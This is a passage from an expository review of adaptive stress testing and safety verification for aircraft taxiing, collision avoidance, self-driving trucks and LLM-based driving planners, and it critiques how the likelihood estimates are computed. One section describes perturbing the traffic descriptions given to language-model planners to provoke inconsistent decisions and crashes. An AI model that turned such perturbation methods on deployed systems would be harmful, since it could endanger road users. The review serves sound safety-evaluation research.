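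Guo, Brittain and Wei also left likelihood out of the reward in their 2023 paper, *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance with Adaptive Stress Testing*. They tested a learned system that keeps aircraft apart by telling them to speed up or slow down. In each simulation, 30 aircraft flew along two crossing routes. One, two or five of them were adversaries that tried to get close to other aircraft by changing speed, and the rest used the tested system. The adversaries trained one neural network on their combined experience, and each then used it to make its own decisions.

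Over 200 simulations, the researchers measured the average number of aircraft that came into conflict with another, and compared the trained adversaries with ones that changed speed at random.

| Adversaries | Aircraft in conflict, trained adversaries | Aircraft in conflict, random adversaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 |

Training the adversaries made a large difference when there were only one or two, but with five, random speed changes were almost as disruptive as trained behavior. Most conflicts involved an adversary, and the tested system may have had no way to avoid some of them, which again raises the question of whether the system was at fault.

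Another of their experiments had no adversaries, so every aircraft used the tested system. The search changed only the minimum and maximum speeds allowed in the simulation. With the worst settings it found, 5.40 aircraft per simulation came into conflict, compared with 2.60 for the worst settings found by random sampling. These conflicts are better evidence of a weakness in the tested system, since no aircraft was directed to cause them.

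### Language models as planners

*ASTPrompter* (2024) searches for unsafe output from language models, using the likelihood of text instead of the likelihood of physical events. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) tested language models that make driving decisions. The model reads a description of highway traffic and chooses one of five actions, such as braking or changing lanes. The researchers used AST on three open models: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and Dolphin 3.0 and Qwen 3 with 8 billion each.

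The search stops the traffic at one moment and changes only the description. It can remove information about position, speed, acceleration or lane. It can also add noise to the numbers, shuffle the details, remove worked examples, and choose between a cautious and an aggressive driving instruction. At least one of the four types of information must remain, which leaves 15 combinations. Each of the other four features has two options, so there are 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 possible settings.

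The search collects five decisions from the model for each setting it visits. In the main experiments, it is rewarded for changes that increase disagreement among these decisions. The reward doesn't depend on how likely a change is, so losing a reliable sensor counts the same as losing one that often fails. Chakraborty and colleagues note that testers could add a penalty for unlikely sensor failures.

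The search covered 20 traffic scenes for each model. The table gives the share of visited settings in which the five decisions included at least three different actions.

| Model | Nearly all settings | About a quarter, up to seven changes | About a quarter, up to five changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Dolphin | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen | 24% | 18% | 27% |

Qwen was clearly the most consistent. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a partial search is efficient because it gives a similar picture with about a quarter of the testing. However, the share of bad settings among those it visited was about the same as in a survey of nearly all settings, and a search that was good at finding bad settings should have produced a higher share. Visiting a random quarter of the settings would probably have worked just as well.

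A model that makes the same dangerous decision five times shows no disagreement, so the researchers also tried a version that rewarded bad driving outcomes. This version found types of description that led Qwen to crash in new drives, though the researchers say it was hard to cause crashes consistently.

They also used the stored results to predict when a model would be inconsistent in new scenes. Predictions based on nearly all settings scored 0.85 for Qwen, 0.63 for Llama and 0.56 for Dolphin, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on one of the partial searches scored only 0.45 for Llama and gave a false alarm for every scene in which Llama was consistent. The predictions are therefore too unreliable to use as a general warning system. The three models are also small, so these results are weak evidence about the much more capable models available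 by late 2026.

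## What the results depend on and what they cannot prove

AST ranks failures by their likelihood under the disturbance model, so the ranking can be wrong if that model doesn't match real-world disturbances.

Lee and colleagues write that, with ACAS X, failures in which a pilot suddenly climbs or dives towards a passing aircraft are even rarer than their model predicts. The simulator left out the traffic alerts that the real system gives pilots well before it tells them to manoeuvre, and a pilot who knows about the other aircraft is less likely to make this mistake.

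A model can also make a failure look too rare. AST normally treats disturbances at different times as independent, so it scores a pedestrian's steady drift to one side in the crosswalk tests as a series of unrelated disturbances. Suppose a sensor reads one standard deviation too far to the left for ten steps in a row. If the ten errors are independent, this path has e⁻⁵, or about 1/150, of the probability density of a path with no error. If they are a single error that lasts all ten steps because the sensor is misaligned, the ratio is e^(−1/2), or about 0.6. Real sensors go out of alignment, so a search that assumes independence can rank an ordinary fault far too low.

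Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation, adding errors to the perceived position of another vehicle during a highway cut-in. Real sensor noise is expensive to measure and differs between devices, so instead of modelling it they used the largest errors that a sensor specification would allow. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation of the error along the road was 2 metres. They argue that any sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This gives engineers a requirement they can check, but it limits only the size of the errors. A sensor whose small errors always point the same way could meet it and still cause more collisions than the model suggests.

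### Comparing the likelihood of two failures

Path likelihoods are hard to compare even when the disturbance model is right. In the taxiing tests, Julian and colleagues give a log-likelihood for each failure they found. The last column of this table is a recalculation in different units.

| Noise per pixel | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood in the paper | Log-likelihood in pixel units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
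| 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 | −47.5 |
| 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 | −6.1 |

Their formula is a normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They do not state σ, but the published values match a standard normal density evaluated at the noise divided by 0.01. Noise of 0.040 is then 4 standard deviations, which gives a log density of −0.92 − 4²/2 = −8.92 per step and −98.1 over 11 steps. On this scale, the short, strong attack is more likely than the long, weak one.

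The formula as written gives the density per unit of pixel brightness instead. This density is 100 times higher, so each step adds log 100, or about 4.6. The 11-step path gains about 51 and the 26-step path gains about 120, which reverses their order.

Changing the units multiplies the density by the same factor at every step, so it can change the ranking of paths with different lengths but not of paths with equal lengths. One remedy is to extend the 11-step path with 15 steps of zero noise. The short attack is then more likely on both scales, by a factor of about a million.

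The formula also depends only on the largest change to any pixel, so it gives a pattern that Marabou computed to turn the rudder the same likelihood as random speckle of the same strength. If each pixel were equally likely to become brighter or darker, the chance of all 128 changing in the harmful direction in a single image would be 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. The log-likelihoods are a reasonable way to rank attacks by strength, but they are not evidence of how often camera noise would push an aircraft off a taxiway.

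### From one path to a probability

Lipkis and Agogino warn that people can easily misread AST's densities as signs of exceptionally low risk. For example, the densities that Lee and colleagues report for two near mid-air collisions, 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, are not the chances of those collisions per flight.

The probability density of the most likely failure can differ greatly from the probability of failure, as it does in the simple runway problem that Lipkis and Agogino used to test their probability estimates. An aircraft starts slightly off the centreline, ten random gusts push it sideways, and it fails if it ends up more than 1 unit away. The starting offset has a standard deviation of 0.1, and each gust has one of 0.03. The most likely failure starts about 0.53 off the centreline and drifts another 0.047 with each gust. Its density is about 2.6, while the probability of failure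 is about 4 in 10 trillion. Measuring distance in units 100 times smaller would cut the density to 2.6 × 10⁻²² and leave the probability unchanged.

The density of a single path is the height of a curve at one point. To get the probability of a failure mode, a tester has to find the area under the curve by adding up the density over all the similar paths that also fail.

Lipkis and Agogino use importance sampling. At each step, they have a 95% chance of shifting the random gust by the amount their trained adversary suggests; otherwise they leave it unchanged. To correct for these shifts, they then weight each failure, so that one whose path became 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure.

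These weights can make the estimate unreliable. Leaving 5% of gusts unshifted keeps the weight below 20 at each step, but over ten steps the limit is 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, so a few runs can dominate the result. Estimates also come out too low when the adversary has not finished learning, which makes the system look safer than it is.

Newer methods try to sample the whole range of failures. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) introduced DiFS, which uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. The model generates sequences of disturbances, the algorithm keeps those that bring the system closest to failure, and the model trains on them before generating more. On five test problems with up to 1,200 dimensions, DiFS's samples matched the true distribution of failures better than the baseline methods'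 samples did.

Warner and colleagues compared DiFS with AST on the commercial truck planner.

| Method | Test runs | Runs ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

AST needed much less computation than DiFS, but its collisions tended to follow a single pattern. DiFS found collisions that were more varied and more likely, with an average log-probability of about −1,490, compared with −2,870 for AST. Some of that gap may come from collisions happening at different times. Warner and colleagues also describe the DiFS failures as about as likely as ordinary Monte Carlo runs. This comparison has the same flaw as the taxiing one, because the Monte Carlo figures cover the whole simulation while the failure figures stop at the collision.

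A high failure rate alone is a poor measure of a search. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) also scores samplers on how well they match the most common failures and how much of the full range of failures they cover. Even with a good sampler, engineers still have to check whether the system could have avoided each failure. In four of the nine collisions that DiFS produced in its 300 test runs, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash.

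### Weather and shadows instead of pixel noise

Testers can also choose disturbances that are easier to imagine happening in the real world. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to follow a runway's centreline. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for failures by varying simulation conditions. They varied the time of day, cloud, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading in the X-Plane flight simulator, rather than altering pixels.

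Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The testers often started it further away, so they gave it ten seconds to get within that distance and required it to stay there. The aircraft met this requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%.

TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, at runway intersections and, surprisingly, on clear afternoons, when the runway was bright and easy to see. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they turned shadows off in the simulator, the afternoon problem disappeared. They also gave the steering controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, and every failure they retested went away, so the network's estimates had caused those failures.

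They then retrained the network on the same number of images, spread evenly over the range of conditions. The success rate rose to 83%, and the share of runs that left the runway fell to 0.6%. The runway crossing still caused failures and needed extra training images of its own.

Fremont and colleagues argue that failures like these could easily happen in reality, unlike attacks on individual pixels. This is a fair point, and an engineer can fix a failure caused by a shadow. But their percentages are not accident rates either, because a third of the runs had rain, every daylight hour was equally likely, and the aircraft could start 8 metres off the centreline and 30 degrees off course. Varying the weather also can't replace varying the pixels, because a search can find only the kinds of failure that its disturbances can cause.

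### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

A failure in simulation may come from the simulator instead of the system under test. Detailed simulators reduce this risk but run slowly, and AST needs many runs. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) therefore looks for failures in a faster, less detailed simulator and then adapts them to a detailed one.

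The search uses the backward algorithm. It first replays a failure from the simpler simulator in the detailed one, stopping ten steps before the end, so it only has to learn how to cause a crash in those last steps. Once it succeeds, it starts four steps earlier, and so on back to the beginning. The search can depart from the original path, so it can find a crash that is similar but not identical. If it moves back five times in a row without finding a crash, it rejects the original failure as an artefact of the simpler simulator.

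They tested this on the same kind of crosswalk scenario as before, with four differences between the simulators.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Detailed steps after transfer | Detailed steps without transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Rounded numbers | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filter for noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
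| No simulated lidar | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The transfer cut the number of detailed steps by between 56% and 95%. The failures it found also scored as more likely than those found by searching the detailed simulator directly. But these percentages leave out the steps in the simpler simulator, and in the first three cases the total number of steps went up. Without the noise filter, for instance, the method saves time only if a step in the simpler simulator takes less than about 23% as long as a detailed one.

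That condition is easy to meet with a professional simulator. In NVIDIA's DriveSim, the search found a crash in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours, about 9 seconds per step. The tested car was still the simple rule-based one.

Koren and colleagues also tried reusing the neural network that had learned to cause crashes in the simpler simulator. They report that this was even faster in three cases, needing as few as 2,750 steps in the detailed simulator. In several other attempts, the reused network found no failures, although a new network did. They suggest that the old network's behavior had become too fixed for it to explore. They also warn that some failures in the detailed simulator may not exist in the simpler one, and that starting from known failures could make these harder to find.

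None of this tests whether either simulator matches reality. Julian and colleagues suggest checking X-Plane against a real aircraft on a taxiway, but leave it to future work. Warner and colleagues also did not examine the gap between simulation and real driving. The ACAS X tests rely less on simulation because they ran the FAA's actual software and simulated only the pilots, sensors and aircraft around it.

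Some evidence from outside AST is more encouraging. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) cites 2026 work by Ward and colleagues showing that failures found in world models can carry over to real systems. A world model is a neural network that learns to generate what a system would observe. This finding supports testing in simulation in general, but it does not validate the particular simulators used for AST.

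Testers could also use a few expensive tests to check the results of cheap ones. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) pairs a system that is cheap to test with a target that is expensive to test, and uses results from both to choose which scenarios to run on the target, so as to find many different failures within a fixed budget. If the target were a real vehicle on a test track, the same runs would show how often simulated failures also occur on the real vehicle.

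### When the search finds nothing

An AST search that finds no failure does not show that the system is safe. The tree search is mathematically guaranteed to converge on the best path as the number of iterations grows without limit, but the guarantee does not cover how close the search is after 2,000 iterations.

The taxiing results show that a search can miss the most likely failure by a wide margin. With noise of 0.035 at every step, the search found a 21-step failure with a log-likelihood of −147.9. Allowing it to choose zero noise as well made the search harder, and it returned a 35-step failure at −215.9, even though the 21-step path was still available. The second failure is also less likely in pixel units, at about −55 compared with −51.

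The results depend just as much on tuning. Warner and colleagues tried AST with four learning rates, which control how quickly the network changes during training. Two of them produced collisions in 96% of runs, and the other two in 3%. A tester who had tried only one of the less effective rates could have concluded that the truck was much harder to crash than it was.

Ordinary random sampling can put an upper limit on the failure rate even when it finds no failures. For example, zero collisions in 2,000 Monte Carlo runs means, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate under the disturbance model is below about 0.15%. An AST search that finds no collisions provides no such limit, because it does not draw disturbances in their natural proportions. A tester might therefore use AST to look for failures and random sampling to limit how probable they could be.

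### Proofs also rest on a model

Formal verification can rule out failures, but only within a mathematical model. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues applied it to the taxiing network that Julian and colleagues had tested with AST.

The proof had to specify which images it covered, but nobody can write down every set of 128 pixel values that looks like a runway. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot distinguish from real examples. Their generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation, such as whether a painted dash is in view. They connected its output to the taxiing network. The combined network has 4 inputs instead of 128, which is few enough to analyse completely.

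They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool calculated the smallest and largest steering commands that any generated image could cause. From these, they worked out every cell the aircraft could reach one step later. If no sequence of these steps takes the aircraft from a given starting cell to a position off the runway, the aircraft is safe from that cell. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the calculation overestimates where the aircraft can go.

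The proof showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, as long as its heading error is reasonably small. If it starts on the runway and within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it also reaches a small area near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

This does not contradict the failures that AST found, because AST added noise to the images and the proof covers only clean images from the generator. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. It produced odd artefacts when the two extra numbers were near their limits, so they narrowed the range of each from ±1 to ±0.8, which leaves 64% of the original combinations. They also measured how far each training image was from the nearest one the generator could make. Most were close, but proving something about a generated image does not prove it about a similar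 training image. They left other weather and times of day to future work, so their result would not have ruled out a problem like TaxiNet's with shadows.

Later work makes the calculation more precise or changes what it covers. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) analyses several steps as one large network, which reduces the overestimate. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) doesn't use generated images. It assumes that the taxiing network's estimates are wrong by at most a given amount, so the proof depends on that limit being correct. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) simplifies TaxiNet's output to five bands of position and three of heading. The central position band extends 1.6 metres either side of the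 centreline, so this model can't represent Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres.

Akinwande and colleagues replace the GAN with a world model whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions rather than a range of numbers with no physical meaning. Their method first looks for failures by random sampling, and attempts a proof only where it finds none. On an emergency braking problem with greyscale images from an existing GAN, it determined whether the car was safe or would fail from every starting state, while the best earlier method left 38% of states undecided. With colour images from their own world model, it did so for more than 80% of states. They used the taxiing problem only to check the quality of the images. They also say that any guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the image model is faithful.
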